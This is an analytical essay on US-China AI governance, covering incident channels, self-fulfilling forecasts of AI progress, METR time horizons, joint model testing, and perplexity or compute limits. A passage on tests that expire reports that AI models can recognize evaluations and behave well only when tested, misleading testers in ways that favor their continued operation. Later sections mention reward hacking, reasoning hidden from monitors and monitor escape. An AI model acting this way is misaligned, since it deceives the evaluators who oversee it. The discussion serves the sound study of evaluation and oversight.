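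A common list of risks would help negotiators. Before the September session, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. MacCarthy and Schonander's suggested agenda overlaps with the assessments, since it includes cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and failures that damage critical infrastructure.

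The governments do not seem to have shared definitions for the incident channel, where they would matter most. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two sides lack common criteria for when an incident calls for a warning, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The assessments may have helped specialists in both countries discuss the same dangers, but the governments have yet to turn any such discussion into a working rule.

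### Preventing accidents while racing

Both governments still appear to expect gains from competing. On the day of the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is. That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House that same day. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he accepted minimum guardrails, which was a small change. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he spoke against global AI regulation the same day.

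Before the September talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, said Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced AI models enough. In comments carried by ThePrint, he said he thought both sides wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders. Wanting this does not mean that either government expected to lose the AI race.

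The chip trade shows more directly what each side expects. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they could buy under license, because they were trying to build their own. He thought the companies were "probably many years behind". If his account is right, Beijing is giving up computing power now because it expects Chinese chips to become good enough, while Washington expects them to remain inferior for years. The companies' purchases are harder to dismiss than speeches, though Bessent had a political reason to describe the American lead as large.

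The two governments also disagree about how China has kept up. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless". Officials in Washington who believe the accusation may expect the American lead to grow if they can stop the copying. They also have a reason to doubt that Beijing would keep an agreement on AI.

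China is also building a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and said it offered "optics" more than clear commitments. The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. This competition for partners is weaker evidence than the chip purchases, because a government can compete in this way and still fear the same accidents as its rival.

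On this evidence, the two governments are mainly managing accidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that the notification system required only an acknowledgment of "shared vulnerabilities", not strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thought that the system was easily achievable but that "little will change" in the competition. The assessments may have influenced which accidents officials worry about without changing what either government expects from the race.

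The talks could still change those expectations. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn about the United States too. If each side revised an overconfident estimate of its own position, a wider agreement would be easier to reach.

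Preventing accidents could also make an agreement to limit the race less likely. Suppose each government puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, so that their estimates of America's chance differ by 0.3. If the expected harm from racing is 0.2 for each side, mainly because of possible accidents, the combined harm of 0.4 exceeds that gap and an agreement is possible. If a good incident channel reduces the harm to 0.1 each, the total falls to 0.2, and no agreement is acceptable to both because the race is now safe enough to continue. The channel would still be worth having for the accidents it prevents.

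## How forecasts of AI progress differ from assessments of physical systems

Governments can set up an incident channel without agreeing on where AI is heading. To negotiate limits on the AI race, they would need some shared idea of how fast AI will improve, because each side's expected gain from racing depends on it. Experts from rival states have produced shared estimates before, for seismic waves, smoke and carbon dioxide. Unlike the speed of seismic waves, AI progress can change in response to a forecast, because the companies and governments that read the forecast also decide what to build.

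### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy correctly in public, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a modern example. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the traffic gets heavier.

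Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a published forecast can still come true, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year. They assumed that the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast, without jumps. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. The outcomes form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, which must touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one correct forecast exists.

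Suppose a joint panel publishes a forecast that AI will reach some agreed level in x years, and it actually takes T years. If shorter forecasts attract more investment, T might equal 4 + 0.5x. AI would then reach that level in 6 years if the panel forecast 4, and in 10 years if it forecast 12. The forecast would be correct only if it were 8 years.

The panel could find that number by trial and error if it could start again each time. A forecast of 4 produces 6, a forecast of 6 produces 7, a forecast of 7 produces 7.5, and so on toward 8. An earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this kind of correction succeeds for machine learning models whose predictions alter the data they later learn from. It succeeds here because moving the forecast by a year moves the outcome by only half a year. If governments overreacted, so that T = 20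 − 1.5x, the only correct forecast would still be 8, but a panel that started at 7 would move to 9.5, then 5.75, then 11.4, missing by more each time.

AI will reach a given level for the first time only once, so a real panel would have to know in advance how governments would respond to its forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If governments had expected 12 years and moved only halfway toward the published forecast x, T would be 7 + 0.25x, and the correct forecast would be about 9.3 years instead of 8.

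Governments also make all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to start a national program, and these decisions break the continuity condition. Suppose any forecast under 6 years leads them to start a crash program that produces the AI in 3 years, while after any other forecast the AI takes 10 years. A forecast of either 3 or 10 years would then come true. The panel cannot use better evidence to choose between them, because publishing either forecast helps bring it about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this influence on the outcome "steering", as opposed to learning.

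Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. One reader of *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points*, which analyzes such rewards, observes that forecasters can raise their scores by making the outcome more predictable as well as by judging it better. If the crash program had a firm schedule and the slower path did not, forecasters who cared only about their scores would publish 3.

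Suppose a forecast under 6 years frightens governments into a pause, so AI takes 10 years, while a forecast of 6 years or more convinces them that they have time for a sprint, so it takes 3. Then no public forecast comes true. Ordinary markets may have the same problem. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

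*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can still be right on average, even when the response to their forecasts jumps, if they choose those forecasts partly at random. In this example, the panel could publish "just under six years" with probability 3/7 and "six years" with probability 4/7. The average arrival time would be 6 years, as forecast, but AI would always arrive in either 10 years or 3. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass such tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Such forecasts would be of little use to a government that has to plan for one future.

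### Bargaining over the forecast

If two rivals appointed the panel and approved its text, each would have reason to negotiate over the forecast as it would over a treaty. If a forecast of 3 years and a forecast of 10 years would each come true once published, a government that expects to win a crash program would want the panel to publish 3, and one that expects to lose would want 10. Experts on both sides could honestly defend their own government's number.

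Scientists' positions at Geneva in 1959 also followed their nationality. But the seismic magnitude of a one-kiloton test in Nevada did not depend on the outcome of the talks, and seismologists eventually determined it.

Both governments might prefer to avoid the race. Publishing a forecast of 10 would then work as an informal agreement not to start one, but only while each believed the other was keeping to it. A government that suspected a secret program would behave as if the panel had said 3.

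If short forecasts lead to pauses, a government that wants a pause has an incentive to push for a short forecast, even though this would damage the panel's reputation. If a panel warns that an AI capability is 5 years away and the warning leads to a pause, it will look like a false alarm when the capability hasn't arrived after 8 years. The next warning may then have less effect, even though the first one worked.

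These examples assume strong reactions, but nobody has measured how much forecasts affect when AI arrives. Some evidence suggests that assessments change expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a November report on Anthropic's research moved many people toward shorter timelines. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Mowshowitz gives no figures, and people can change their expectations without changing what they build or fund.

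### Measuring AI without a natural unit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited yield, a physical quantity that both governments defined the same way. AI capability has no comparable measure. The closest is the "time horizon" used by METR, a U.S. nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models try the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

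The result depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours. If its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, it has four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance, on 2-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. If the odds instead fall to a quarter with each doubling, its 80% horizon is 4 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that, for recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

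Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount, unlike steps of seismic magnitude, which are always equal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

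The longest tasks are the hardest to calibrate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper end of that range is about 13 times the lower end, compared with four times for the seismic estimates that American officials in the 1980s considered too vague.

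The trend is more reliable than the levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four to seven months, an error of that size moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five to eight months. Rivals could therefore disagree about the level and still roughly agree on the timing. (One possible bias remains unchecked, since METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks.)

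The effect of a longer horizon on the balance of power is much harder to predict, because no formula converts hours of software work into military or economic advantage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in estimates of danger. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and combine their probabilities. If a pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails in one of every 50 emergencies, both will fail about once in 5,000 years. This method works only if engineers can specify the failures in advance, which nobody can do for AI systems that perform open-ended tasks. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best way to model AI risks.

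### Tests that expire and models that recognize them

A good test of AI may stay useful for only months. When METR revised its test suite in January 2026, it more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as already "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could solve most of it. A saturated test can show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, but gives little idea of how far beyond that level it might be.

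Negotiations are slow compared with AI progress. In 1987 and 1988, eleven months passed between the superpowers' agreement to improve verification and their first joint measurement. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it would grow roughly three to seven times in eleven months. If rivals spent a year agreeing on a test, it might no longer show differences in ability between their models.

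METR has responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November, and the rest of its title describes these capabilities as harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI tests in one of these tasks, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these stay useful as tests for longer, but people have to judge the answers. A computer can check whether a program runs, but American and Chinese graders might disagree in good faith about whether a research idea is good.

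Some models also recognize when they are being tested. The United Nations panel warns that leading systems are getting better at this and at producing misleading results that favor their continued operation. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real uses, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those it recognizes. Testers would measure a rate of about 2%. More tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%, just as repeated seismic readings could not correct a mistaken allowance for Soviet rock.

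### Evidence that companies hold

AI companies hold much of the best evidence about future progress. For 11 weeks from August to October 2026, a small METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal test results, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Depending on how the team analyzed the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. It dropped to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

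Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers".

People with access to non-public information reached different conclusions from those the public could draw. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it called a speed-up of more than a factor of 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models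 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But after seeing the non-public data, METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A foreign government with only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

Anthropic's explanation for the redactions also raises a problem for any joint assessment. A rival may learn which methods work from an account of why AI is improving. Suppose a rival has ten promising research directions, only one of which will succeed, and needs a month to try each. It will take 5.5 months on average to find the right one. A report that rules out five of the wrong ones cuts this to 3 months, and a report that identifies the right one cuts it to 1. The side that is behind therefore gains more from full disclosure, and the side that is ahead has a reason to refuse it even if it wants an agreement.

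### What forecasters got right and wrong

Forecasters have done best when predicting test scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 2025 results with the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. In the table, a RE-Bench score of 1 equals human expert performance.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
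|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

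Forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects on the world, which are mostly what rival governments care about. Revenue was almost twice what they predicted, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which it did.

Broader groups of experts often predicted slower AI progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction. The institute's later surveys follow a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives early results from that panel, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update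 Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. Some of the outcomes below come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Will AI solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040? | Experts 60% | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
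| What will the longest 80% time horizon be at the end of 2026? | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |
| What will OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue be at the end of 2026? | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| What will hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost in 2024? | Superforecasters $4.50 per kilogram, experts $3.50 | $7.50 |
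| How much carbon dioxide will machines capture from the air in 2024? | Superforecasters 0.32 million tonnes, experts 0.60 | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts' forecast for the Millennium Prize, which covers seven famous mathematical problems, was not exactly wrong, since they thought success within 15 years more likely than not. But OpenAI's solution came about a year after the forecast. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers expected such a result in about 2054. The misses partly reflect the same mistake, because one unexpected surge in AI affected several questions. The last two rows suggest that experts have trouble forecasting new technology in general, since they were also much too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

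Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress, so assuming faster progress would not have fixed the forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicted AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. Todd thinks AI company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

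In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the formula. A joint panel forecasting test scores might therefore add little beyond publishing the trend.

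Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the tournament, participants' accuracy so far had no relationship to their views on threats to humanity's survival. In the 2026 panel survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AI could outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Half of Epoch AI's respondents expected a stronger form of AI by 2030. Two governments could therefore each find serious forecasters to support opposite policies.

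### Which differences run deep

AI forecasters' mixed record and disputed units of measurement have precedents in physical science. In 1959, American seismologists were far too pessimistic about distinguishing earthquakes from nuclear tests. Nuclear winter researchers relied on assumptions about smoke that nobody could test against a real war. More data could improve both AI forecasts and their units. AI tests become outdated sooner than seismic methods did, but researchers can build new ones if they have funding.

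Secrecy also affected assessments of physical systems. The United States withheld the results of the Joint Verification Experiment, and Soviet scientists supplied no smoke measurements of their own. Governments could require AI companies to share data, as they could with their own weapons laboratories. The obstacle is political, since governments would need new laws and would meet strong commercial resistance.

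Climate science is a better comparison for testing whether AI forecasts are unusual in affecting what they predict, because climate warnings can also lead people to cut emissions. But a given amount of carbon dioxide causes the same warming however many people have read the IPCC's estimate. AI has no equally stable relation between inputs and results, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, and a forecast can draw more people and money into that search. Responses to a forecast can also change AI much sooner than they change the climate. A crash program could have an effect within the period that the forecast covers, whereas the choice of emissions scenario hardly affects warming for 20 years.

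Conditional forecasts remove part of this problem. In the example where no public forecast comes true, a panel could publish forecasts that AI will take 10 years if governments pause and 3 if they sprint. Both can be correct whatever governments do. Rivals could then agree on both and still disagree about which policy to choose, as they do with climate scenarios.

The two statements could still influence that choice. A climate projection seldom makes emitting more attractive, but a credible report that a sprint would take only three years gives each government reason to think that sprinting may be worthwhile and that its rival has read the same report. Even an accurate forecast could therefore start the race. This difference remains, at least for forecasts of AI systems that governments want to be the first to have. A conditional forecast of a disaster that both sides would suffer is more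 like forecasts of nuclear winter, and more likely to discourage a race.

Another difference is that AI models can recognize tests, though this may not be permanent. In 1958, Western delegates could guard against tampering with seismometers by insisting that their own people be in the stations. With AI, inspectors from both countries could watch the same test and both be misled, even if neither government was trying to cheat. Better ways of examining a model's internal activity might solve this, but they are not yet reliable.

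Nuclear testing also carried the risk of helping a rival, and the superpowers limited it by choosing cable measurements over chemical analysis of the debris. Rivals might similarly measure what a finished AI model can do without learning how its developer built it. The next model's abilities are harder to forecast safely, because the developer's unpublished methods are among the best evidence of how good that model will be.

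## Designs for AI forecasts and measurements that rivals could produce together

Rivals could most easily start by testing finished AI models together, because limits and forecasts would require each side to disclose more or accept more claims it cannot check.

### Testing the same models

American and Chinese teams could each download the same open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers. They would agree on a list of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, but each team would write its own instructions and software for the model. Each would seal its results before seeing the other's. They would then exchange full records of what the model did and look for the cause of every large difference. They would need the full records because results alone can hide why two teams disagree. The seismologists of 1959 disagreed partly because they had counted different stations,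 which nobody could have seen from their fitted lines alone.

If one team gets the model to complete 30% of the tasks and the other gets 60%, the first team should raise its estimate of the model's ability most of the way to 60%, rather than to the average of 45%. Poor instructions can explain the lower score, but the model could not have reached the higher one unless it was able to do the tasks or had already seen the answers. The first team can also run the other team's method itself, so a government that had underrated the model would learn this from its own staff.

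Government AI institutes have run three joint exercises through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science:

| Date | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model's general knowledge, invented answers and command of several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
| February 2025 | Whether two open models follow safety rules in ten languages | Safe behavior varies from one language to another |
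| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leak sensitive data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks | Agents can mishandle sensitive data even in harmless tasks, and human and automated graders may disagree |

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the language exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third joint exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). South Korea and Singapore then ran their own test, in which agents had to complete customer service and office tasks without leaking data. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* attributes some of the earlier grading disagreements to differing opinions about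 a task and its context. If friendly institutes disagree about whether an agent leaked something, rivals should agree on definitions of terms like "leak" before they test anything important.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists neither the United States nor China as a participant. The exercises therefore show how to organize joint testing, but not whether rivals would do it.

In the summer of 2025, two commercial rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse.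 Praise for a competitor's model is fairly credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest. The exercise is a limited precedent for rival states, though, because the companies were testing products already on sale and share a legal system and many former colleagues.

Full joint testing would go further than the exchange of methods that Washington expected from Beijing, but it would still cover only the models that participants hand over. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology press report, gives Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests. In November 2026, Anthropic's best released model scored 179.4 and its best internal model scored 186.3. That difference is larger than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, so testers who saw only released models would have been at least one version behind.

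### Predicting text as a yardstick

Governments or companies that want to limit AI need a number that each can measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text it has never seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign. The result is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower number means better predictions.

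On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. This gain is more significant than it sounds, because most tokens are either easy to guess or nearly impossible, and much of a model's skill shows in the few in between.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers' methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. It proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone. The proposal is quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of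 about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

Models may reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's figure has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent pace, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. The pace is uncertain because OpenAI used only a small sample of text, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a suspicion that the sudden bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

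Two rival states could each supply newly written text, half in English and half in Chinese, that no model had trained on. Developers would run their models on it in a room with inspectors from both countries, and only the final score would leave the room. That score would reveal little about how a developer built its model. The CORRTEX recorders of 1988 limited disclosure in a similar way, keeping the timing of a pulse and discarding the rest of the signal. If both governments trusted the scores, each could see how near the other was to the limit and would have less reason to fear a surprise.

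The inspectors would have to correct for how each model divides text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 60, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.60 and 0.40. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an uncorrected comparison would put Anthropic's models much nearer any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference. If the passage has 400 characters, both models score 0.15.

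Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Anthropic's capability index shows how much this matters:

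| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Du (2024) found that models with equal loss perform equally well on many tasks, but those models shared data, tokenization and architecture. Competing developers' models differ in all three, and in how much reinforcement learning they receive.

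Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer could raise it by changing the last steps of pretraining and still have an equally good product. Making a finished model look weaker, by contrast, would lose the developer sales or require lying. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns that letter zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Even then, honest changes in method might be hard to tell from cheating.

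The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Faults in the rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic gave four recent models similar later training and found that those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in its audits, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. The evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly admits, because the strongest model was also the best at recognizing tests. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot see it.

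The objection about reinforcement learning seems decisive against using loss alone, but Pachocki had already pointed out this gap and proposed "other measurements" too, so the two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggest. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can escape its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators work inside the company to check such figures. Companies might accept this from evaluators from their own country, but it is hard to imagine the American government letting Chinese evaluators in.

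A limit on finished models also lets research continue. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers would accumulate better methods they were not allowed to use. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a company that observed a limit for two years could get about nine times as much from the same computing power once it abandoned the limit. Each government would know that the other could do this, so the limit might become less stable the longer it lasted. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal if a credible third party enforces it. Pachocki did not name one, and Washington and Beijing would struggle to agree on one.

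### Training compute and the missing constant

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has been the most popular measure among regulators. California and New York both apply their main AI safety laws to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Between June and November, the score of Anthropic's best released model on its index rose from 169.9 to 179.4.

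Estimating a model's ability from its compute is like estimating a nuclear test's yield from its seismic magnitude. The slope may be well known, but the estimate also depends on a constant, which was determined by the rock for nuclear tests and is determined by the quality of the methods for AI. Suppose a new model uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the legal threshold, but its developer's methods are three times as efficient as last year's. The model will be as capable as one that needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations last year, well over the threshold.

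Seismologists could solve their problem by calibrating each site once, because the rock under a test site such as Semipalatinsk does not change. The constant for AI differs between companies and changes within months, and estimating it would require a company to reveal how good its methods are. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations will take only about 10²⁵ in two years.

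This also makes violations harder to detect. Some proposals for international agreements assume that inspectors could watch every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such plans, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest, which may have used more than 10²⁶. That is a fair point about today's models, but the problem would still arise later. Kaplan thinks a developer with no limit on its research might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in one training run.

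Governments should still count compute, because developers need a lot of it for experiments as well as for training. The total a country owns is a rough guide to how fast its researchers can work, even if the size of one training run no longer predicts the result well.

### Forecasts with stated conditions

Compute is more useful as a condition in a forecast than as a measure of AI ability. Climate scientists forecast warming for a given path of emissions, and experts from rival states could similarly forecast AI progress for a given limit on compute. They would agree on scenarios that vary compute, policy and how much AI automates research. Each state's team would write down its estimates before seeing the other's. The teams would then publish both sets of estimates, with the reasons for any differences, instead of negotiating a single number.

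Two rival teams could forecast how likely it is that a model from the United States or China will complete at least half of 200 secret programming tasks by 31 December 2027, if no developer in either country trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations between 1 March and that date. Each team would write 100 tasks, and skilled programmers would confirm that each takes about 40 hours. That step alone would take 8,000 hours, or about four working years. The teams would fix the cost allowed per task, let each model try once and have a computer check the programs.

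The two teams estimate how likely AI is to at least double the speed of research under the limit, then how likely a model is to pass in each case:

| | American team, first estimate | American team, revised | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least doubles research speed | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| A model passes if it does | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A model passes if it does not | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall chance that a model passes | 60% | 45% | 35% |

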